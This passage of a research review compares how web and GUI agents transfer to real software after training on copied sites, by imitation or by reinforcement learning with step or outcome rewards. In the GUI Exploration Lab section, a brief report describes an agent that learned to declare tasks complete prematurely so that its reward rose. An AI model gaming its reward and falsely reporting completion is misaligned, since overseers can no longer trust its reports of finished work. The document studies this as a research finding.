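Three of these projects tested their agents on live sites:

| Training sites | Model | Live test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreated (Chae and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% |
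| Recreated (Chae and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B | 220 tasks from Online-Mind2Web | 11.4% | 24.5% |
| Invented or recorded (Kar and colleagues) | Qwen3-VL-8B | Average of three tests | 24.8% | 35.6% |
| Simulated computers (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 26.4% | 45.7% |
| Simulated computers (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Online-Mind2Web | 69.6% | 80.8% |

Every model improved, so training on copies of websites can help on real ones. The rows can't be compared with one another because the agents use different software and the tests have different step limits and judges.

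The recreated sites offer the cleanest separation between training and test. Chae and colleagues excluded websites that appear in the test, and the judge model that scored the test had no role in training. They collected attempts and fine-tuned the models on those that passed the program's check, so training again used only successes. On that test, the Qwen model completed 16 more tasks after training and the Llama model 29 more. However, the paper's scores for easy, medium and hard tasks are inconsistent with its totals, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain. On WebArena-Lite, which isn't live, the two models completed 10 and 16 more of the 165 tasks, respectively. Scores on both tests generally rose with the number of recreated sites.

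The invented sites seem to account for Weblica's results on live websites. The final model scored the same on all three live tests as the version trained only on invented sites. The version trained on recordings scored lower on Online-Mind2Web (35.3% against 39.2%) and on WebTailBench, a test of less common web tasks, but slightly higher on DeepShop, a shopping test. Mixing the two kinds of site brought no further improvement.

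Kar and colleagues drew up their list of skills by analysing attempts at Online-Mind2Web's tasks, so information about that test may have leaked into training. Any leak probably had little effect, because the model gained 10.6 points on Online-Mind2Web, compared with 10.1 on DeepShop and 11.7 on WebTailBench, neither of which was used to draw up the list.

The gain on real sites was also nearly as large as the model's 13.7-point gain on new invented ones (from 56.9% to 70.6%). Its accuracy at locating targets on ScreenSpot-Pro hardly changed (54.7% before training and 55.3% after), so it must have become better at deciding what to do. These gains include the effect of imitating a larger model's successful rollouts before reinforcement learning. The tasks for the imitation stage came from a pool covering 146,000 live websites, which may include some of the test sites.

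WildAWM's gains are surprising given that its models imitated solutions to only 100 tasks and then practised on 208 others. The larger model's score on WebArena also rose from 53.5% to 67.3%. A plausible explanation is that the models mainly learned to use their tools and persist through long tasks, which would help on any site. Because they could use a command line and call tools as well as click, the results don't show how much better they became at using websites through the screen. Some of the test sites may also have been familiar to the models, since the 15 copied websites include well-known ones such as Amazon.

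Zhang and colleagues didn't test on live sites. Their agent is also very different from the others, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and it reads the page's code instead of a screenshot. Their experiment is useful because it separates the effect of repairing the sites from that of the step rewards:

| Training | WebArena subset, 180 tasks | WebShop, 500 tasks | MiniWoB++, 560 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
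| Unrepaired sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward for completion only | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for each step | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The gains were larger on WebShop, a simulated shop, and MiniWoB++, an extended version of the small synthetic pages from 2017, than on WebArena, whose sites are more realistic. On WebArena, the full method completed about 11 more tasks than training on unrepaired sites. Zhang and colleagues suggest that WebShop and MiniWoB++ resemble the invented sites more than WebArena does. If so, training on invented sites may help less as the real sites become more complex.

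### Live sites or copies?

Training on live websites exposes an agent to conditions it will meet in use, including slow pages, odd layouts and content that nobody designed for training. It also makes many more sites available without anyone having to build them for training. WebGym has 127,645 websites, about 50 times as many as Weblica invented.

Tests on live websites give researchers less control. Tasks go out of date, and scores from different months may not be comparable. *OpenWebRL* raises this problem for WebVoyager, one of the older live tests. Some sites also block agents. Chae and colleagues left out 80 of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks for this reason, so their scores apply only to sites that let agents in.

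Practice on live sites is also limited to harmless tasks, such as looking up a price. On a copy of a site, the agent can create accounts, change profiles and place orders, then start again from the same state. Copies are faster too. An action on Weblica's sites takes 50 to 150 milliseconds, down from about 1.5 seconds, which made training 30% to 40% faster overall.

Measuring what copies leave out is harder. Chae and colleagues argue that the gap between a copy and the original is much smaller for websites than for simulated robots, if the copy reproduces the site's functions faithfully. Kar and colleagues are more cautious, and say that their recordings cover only a narrow part of each site and never change, and that their invented sites don't yet have every feature of real ones.

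Direct tests of the gap tend to be small. *WebFactory* (2026) trains an agent on offline sites and tests it on the real Amazon, Airbnb and Booking, with 30 tasks on each, so one task changes a site's score by more than 3 points.

The most informative experiment would train the same model on live sites and on copies of them, with the same tasks and the same amount of practice. None of these papers includes such an experiment. Chae and colleagues come closest in a second experiment, in which they copied websites from WebArena, trained agents only on the copies and tested them on the originals. The agents kept improving over several rounds of training, and they improved more than agents trained with PAE, an earlier method that trains agents on the original sites and uses a judge model to assign rewards. PAE also generates its tasks differently, and some of them are ambiguous. The result therefore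 suggests that clear tasks and checkable rewards can outweigh the loss of realism. However, WebArena's sites are stable and never block an agent, so they are easier to copy than live sites.

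## Does reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation, and does the choice of reward matter?

Researchers working on GUI agents often repeat the claim that imitation memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, which closely matches the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues. The reasoning is that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes the model towards one recorded answer per screen, such as the exact centre of the Save button, while reinforcement learning reinforces any of the model's own answers that work. If the claim is right, SFT should raise scores on familiar screens but not on new ones, and reinforcement learning should raise scores on both.

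### The first comparisons

Two comparisons from 2025 seemed to support the claim that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation. In one, UI-R1, Lu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B by reinforcement learning on 136 phone examples and another by imitation on 500. They tested both on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional desktop software that looks very different from phone apps. The untrained model scored 11.8%, the imitation-trained copy 10.8%, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning 17.8%.

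The results on ScreenSpot fit the claim less well, because imitation also transferred, though less than reinforcement learning did. Imitation raised the overall score from 65.0% to 75.7%, compared with 83.3% for reinforcement learning. It also raised accuracy on website icons from 43.2% to 63.1%, although the model had trained only on phone screens.

The imitation model also has a problem. Its 500 training examples were the whole phone part of ScreenSpot, which is included in the test. Yet it got only 71.2% of the phone icons right, whereas a model that had memorised its training data would have got nearly all of them. The two copies of the model also trained on different data, since the reinforcement learning set contained only examples that the untrained model had got wrong, and included actions such as scrolling and typing.

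For GUI-R1, Luo and colleagues used the same 3,000 examples for imitation and reinforcement learning. The 3B model scored 12.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro before this training, 13.8% after imitation and 25.2% after reinforcement learning. But imitation went through the data only once, while reinforcement learning went through it nine times. Luo and colleagues limited imitation to one pass to avoid overfitting, but they don't report a longer run showing that overfitting would have occurred. They also filtered the examples to suit GRPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm, by keeping those that a model sometimes got right. The training data covered Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and the web, so the tests don't cleanly measure performance on unfamiliar interfaces.

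### Imitation on one simulated desktop

*WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case of imitation failing to transfer. The researchers took screenshots of a browser-based copy of Windows 11 and read each button's position from the page's code, which gave them 54,425 examples from 2,013 screenshots. They then trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to click the centre of each target.

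Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the model's accuracy on new screenshots of the same simulated desktop from 70.0% to 82.1%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 45.8% halfway through training and recovered only to 47.1% by the end. On OSWorld-G, a click test based on ordinary desktop screens, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 49.0% at the best checkpoint. It also rose slightly on ScreenSpot-v2, so the average across the three outside tests barely changed.

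Li Chen and colleagues then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with a Gaussian click reward, starting from either step 100 or step 900 of the imitation training. They also tried a different kind of imitation, in which a teacher model received the screenshot with a rough hint about the target's position, and the student learned to match the teacher's output probabilities without the hint. Training skipped most answers that missed the target. The teacher was either a running average of the student's weights or a larger model from the same family.

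| Training | Simulated desktop | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-v2 | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 52.2% | 47.5% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| SFT | 82.1% | 47.6% | 49.0% | 85.9% | 60.8% |
| SFT for 100 steps, then RL | 77.2% | 52.7% | 52.4% | 87.7% | 64.3% |
| SFT for 900 steps, then RL | 80.8% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 87.6% | 63.1% |
| Self-teacher | 76.8% | 53.5% | 51.2% | 88.8% | 64.5% |
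| Larger teacher | 76.5% | 54.7% | 50.8% | 89.5% | 65.0% |
| Larger teacher for 100 steps, then RL | 76.5% | 55.7% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Larger teacher for 900 steps, then RL | 79.7% | 53.0% | 51.4% | 88.9% | 64.4% |

The early start was better on average for every kind of imitation. Li Chen and colleagues suspect that long imitation makes the model's answers too uniform for GRPO to work. If the model gives the same coordinates 99% of the time, all eight answers are identical in at least 92% of groups, and those groups have no differences in reward to learn from. If it gives its most common answer only 70% of the time, that happens in about 6% of groups. In their training logs, the model with more imitation produced less varied answers and more groups with equal rewards, which fits this explanation.

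They don't claim to have ruled out other causes. One possibility is that the late start begins with a weaker model, because 900 steps of SFT had already lowered its ScreenSpot-Pro score by several points. After SFT, nearly all of the early start's advantage is on that test. On OSWorld-G it amounts to four of 510 examples, and on ScreenSpot-v2 to about one of 1,272.

The self-teacher result complicates the claim that reinforcement learning transfers better than imitation. The method used no reinforcement learning, yet it averaged 64.5% on the outside tests, about the same as the best result from SFT followed by reinforcement learning. So imitation can transfer if the training answers resemble those the model would give anyway. The soft probabilities may also help, because they show the student several acceptable answers instead of one.

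All these scores come from the checkpoint with the best average on the outside tests, which inflates the scores in every trained row. Three runs of the best configuration differed by less than one point on each test that Li Chen and colleagues report, so variation between runs doesn't explain the 5.4-point gain over the untrained model. But no run applied reinforcement learning directly to the untrained model, so the table doesn't show whether any imitation was needed.

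### Imitation on 87 applications

SFT transferred much better when its data came from many applications. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built the GroundCUA dataset by having people carry out tasks in 87 open-source desktop applications and label nearly everything on 56,000 screenshots. They trained Qwen2.5-VL with SFT on 700,000 examples from the dataset, then with reinforcement learning on 10,000 new ones.

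In a separate experiment, they trained the base 3B model with reinforcement learning alone, using 10,000 examples. The table shows all the 3B results. MMBench-GUI tests clicking on desktop, phone and web screens.

| Test | Untrained | RL alone | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 29.0% | 36.8% | 48.6% | 49.8% |
| OSWorld-G | 37.4% | 48.8% | 62.2% | 64.2% |
| MMBench-GUI | 60.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 77.1% |
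| ScreenSpot-v2 | 81.8% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| UI-Vision | 6.3% | 19.2% | 58.2% | 62.1% |

Imitation raised the GroundCUA model's ScreenSpot-Pro score by almost 20 points, but in WinDOM it lowered the score by about 5. GroundCUA's variety of applications is a likely reason for the difference, but its model also had far more training data and a much lower starting score. Some of the test screens may also have been partly familiar to it, since Feizi and colleagues say they couldn't fully separate the training software from the test software.

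Reinforcement learning after SFT added an average of 2.0 points at 3B and 1.3 at 7B. At 3B, the largest gain was 3.9 points on UI-Vision, which uses mostly the same applications as the training data. The average gain on the other four tests was 1.6 points. If the main benefit of reinforcement learning were transfer to unfamiliar software, the gain should have been smaller on UI-Vision than on the other tests.

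Feizi and colleagues attribute the small gains to the strength of the SFT model, which leaves fewer errors to correct. To support this, they trained five copies of the 3B model by imitation, each on 100,000 examples from a different dataset, and then trained every copy with reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 GroundCUA examples. The copy that had already learned from GroundCUA gained the least. However, the other copies had not seen GroundCUA before the reinforcement learning, so some of their larger gains may come from the new data. Imitation on the same 10,000 examples might have produced those gains too.

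Feizi and colleagues also remeasured the starting model for GTA1. They got 47.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro instead of the 42.0% that GTA1's developers reported, which reduces the gain from GTA1's reinforcement learning from 8.1 points to 2.2. However, they don't claim that reinforcement learning in general can't do much for strong GUI models, and they call for a more detailed study. They tested only small models and a few reward formulas, with short training.

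### Step reward against outcome reward in a simulator

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) introduces a simulator for testing whether an agent can find its way through an unfamiliar program, which click tests can't show. The simulator generates a tree of screens, each with icons that lead to other screens, plus "home" and "back" buttons. The icons are unusual and have random names, so the agent can't rely on knowledge of real apps. A typical task is to get from screen 54 to screen 171.

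The main version has five branches. The researchers used two for imitation, two for reinforcement learning and one for testing. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways:

- Imitation used 60,864 examples, including complete routes from its own two branches.
- Single-step reinforcement learning used 12,439 examples from recorded routes. The step reward gave one point each for the right type of action, a click on the right icon, the right icon name in the explanation, and the right format.
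- Multi-turn reinforcement learning let the agent move through the simulator by itself on 2,162 tasks. The outcome reward was 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise.

The imitation data also included every single-click connection in the test branch, so the model was already familiar with the screens and icons there and only the routes through them were new. To create less familiar interfaces, the researchers changed the icons' pictures, names or positions, or added icons that had no use.

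| Test | Imitation | Step reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps, training branches | 98.9% | 97.6% | 67.3% |
| Recorded steps, test branch | 55.5% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| With new icon pictures | 32.9% | 34.0% | 34.2% |
| With new icon names | 32.0% | 32.1% | 32.7% |
| With new icon positions | 36.2% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| With extra icons | 41.2% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Live tasks, success on one attempt | 14.3% | 17.2% | 17.5% |
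| Live tasks, at least one success in five | 20.9% | 22.3% | 25.2% |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning beat imitation by almost 8 points on new routes, but by no more than about 1 point when the icons looked different or had new names. An agent can't plan a route if it doesn't know what the icons do, and it couldn't learn that by practicing in the old interface. Outcome reward had a clearer advantage over step reward when icons moved or distracting ones appeared, but only by 2 to 3 points.

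On the 2,162 live tasks, the agents trained with outcome reward and step reward differed by about five tasks on a single attempt. With five attempts, the outcome-reward agent solved about 60 more tasks, which suggests that it tries more varied routes. Its advantage was also larger on long routes. On tasks that needed seven steps, it succeeded at least once in five attempts 8.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the step-reward agent and 1.3% for the imitation agent. On two-step tasks, the step-reward agent did better on a single attempt, succeeding 59.7% of the time compared with 52.9% for the outcome-reward agent.

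The researchers illustrate the difference with a few selected attempts. After a wrong turn, the outcome-trained agent pressed "back" and took another route, while the imitation agent clicked on an empty part of the screen until it ran out of steps. An agent that practices on its own mistakes should learn to recover in this way. The results for long routes are consistent with this, though the success rates are very low.

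The two agents differed in more than their rewards. They also trained on different data, and only one of them experienced the consequences of its actions. Their starting points probably differed too. At its first reported checkpoint, the step-reward model scored 55.1% in evaluation, about the same as the imitation model. The outcome-reward model scored 63.5% at its first, close to the step-reward model's final score. If the outcome-reward model was trained from the step-reward model, as the paper's staged approach suggests, the outcome reward added very little to the score on new routes.

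Outcome reward also let the agent take a shortcut in this simple environment. In one version, the agent learned to declare tasks complete too early, and its reward rose while its answers became shorter. The researchers fixed this by restricting the agent mostly to clicks.

All the models received further training on the same 24,000 examples from real interfaces, to test whether the simulator training helped with real software. On AndroidWorld, the models then completed 15 of the 116 tasks after imitation in the simulator, 17 after step reward and 18 after outcome reward. A model with no simulator training completed 14. The order matches the simulator results, but the gaps are too small to confirm it.

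### Transfer between very different environments

A harder test is to train an agent in one environment and evaluate it in another with different actions and goals. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* with five environments: a simulated shop (WebShop), a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world. The models were text-only and read a description of each state, so none of the environments was graphical in this experiment, though WebShop is at least a web task.

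Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained with GRPO in one environment at a time. Scores in the training environment rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger, but scores in the other four environments rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points. Transfer within an environment was much better. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the larger model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

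The average gain is small, but the individual results vary widely. Training on the search engine raised the 7B model's score in the shop by 18.5 points, probably because both require good search queries. Training in the grid world lowered that score from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's dependence on the list of available actions that the grid world supplies at every step. A GUI agent that trains with a list of clickable elements could plausibly come to depend on it in the same way.

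Training in a second environment didn't reliably improve transfer either. After training only in the crafting game, the 7B model scored 38.3% in the shop, but further training in the grid world reduced this to 23.0%. But models usually kept the skills they had already learned. One that trained in the shop and then in the crafting game scored 86.3% in the shop, down from 86.5%.

Xi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning transfers weakly between these environments, but they had no imitation-trained models to show whether imitation would do worse. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026; not the InfiGUI-G1 team) report early experiments in which scores in unseen text environments fell as reinforcement learning continued. Adding an SFT stage beforehand protected the skills covered by its data but worsened performance in environments the data left out.

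They also found that adding a few irrelevant details to the agent's observations during training was an easy way to improve its performance in the other environments. The task and the reward stayed the same, but the agent had to pick out what mattered. A GUI version might add unrelated notifications and banners to the training screens.

### Reward, practice or variety?

When a model trained by reinforcement learning transfers better, there are at least three possible reasons. The reward may accept any answer that works, where imitation insists on one. The agent may have practised on its own mistakes and learned to recover from them. Or the training tasks may simply have been more varied. Most comparisons change more than one of these at once:

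| Comparison | Reward | Practice | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and RL, Lu and colleagues | Different | Different | Different |
| Imitation and RL, Luo and colleagues | Different | Different | Same, but one pass against nine |
| Step and outcome reward, *GUI Exploration Lab* | Different | Different | Different |
| Two to eight reward levels, Feizi and colleagues | Different | Same | Same |
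| RL on four datasets, Feizi and colleagues | Same | Same | Different |
| Plain and busier observations, Liu and colleagues | Same | Same | Same tasks, different observations |

Feizi and colleagues varied how finely the reward distinguished good clicks from bad ones. With two levels, it works like the hit reward. Their final version has six levels, from −1 for a distant miss to 1 for a click near the centre. Average accuracy on three click tests was 65.1% with two levels, 65.2% with four or six, and 64.8% with eight. The exact shape of a click reward therefore seems to matter very little for a model that has already had strong SFT.

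In the MobileGym experiment, which kept the tasks and live practice the same across the comparison, a reward that rejected correct behaviour by accepting only one route to the goal removed about four fifths of the gain. But this was measured on ordinary test tasks in the simulated apps, so it doesn't show how the reward affects transfer to new apps.

The choice of data made more difference than the number of reward levels. Feizi and colleagues trained the original 3B model separately on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets, using the same reward. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score ranged from 30.4% to 36.8%, and GroundCUA produced the highest score. GroundCUA covers varied applications, but it also has cleaner labels and more desktop screens like those in the test, so variety may not fully explain the result.

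Other evidence for variety comes from WebGym, where removing half the subject areas lowered success on unseen websites by 3.5 points. Variety also helped without any reinforcement learning in OpenMobile-2, where imitation transferred better when the same number of rollouts covered more apps. However, Feizi and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they added 10,000 phone and web examples to their reinforcement learning data, an attempt they call preliminary.

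Practice is the hardest of the three to isolate. WinDOM's self-teacher comes close to isolating it for single clicks, because the student learns from answers much like its own and gets no reward beyond the filter on the teacher's answers. Training on a model's mistakes doesn't always help. Feizi and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples that their SFT model had got wrong, but many had faulty labels or several right answers, and new examples worked better.

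Neither result involves an agent dealing with the effects of its own mistake over several screens, as it would in live practice. *GUI Exploration Lab*'s simulator could test this directly, because it holds a complete map and could work out the right next click from any screen, including one the agent reached by mistake. An agent could then practise live with a step reward. Comparing it with the outcome-trained agent on the same tasks would isolate the effect of the reward, and comparing it with an agent that learns the same step reward from recorded routes would isolate the effect of live practice.
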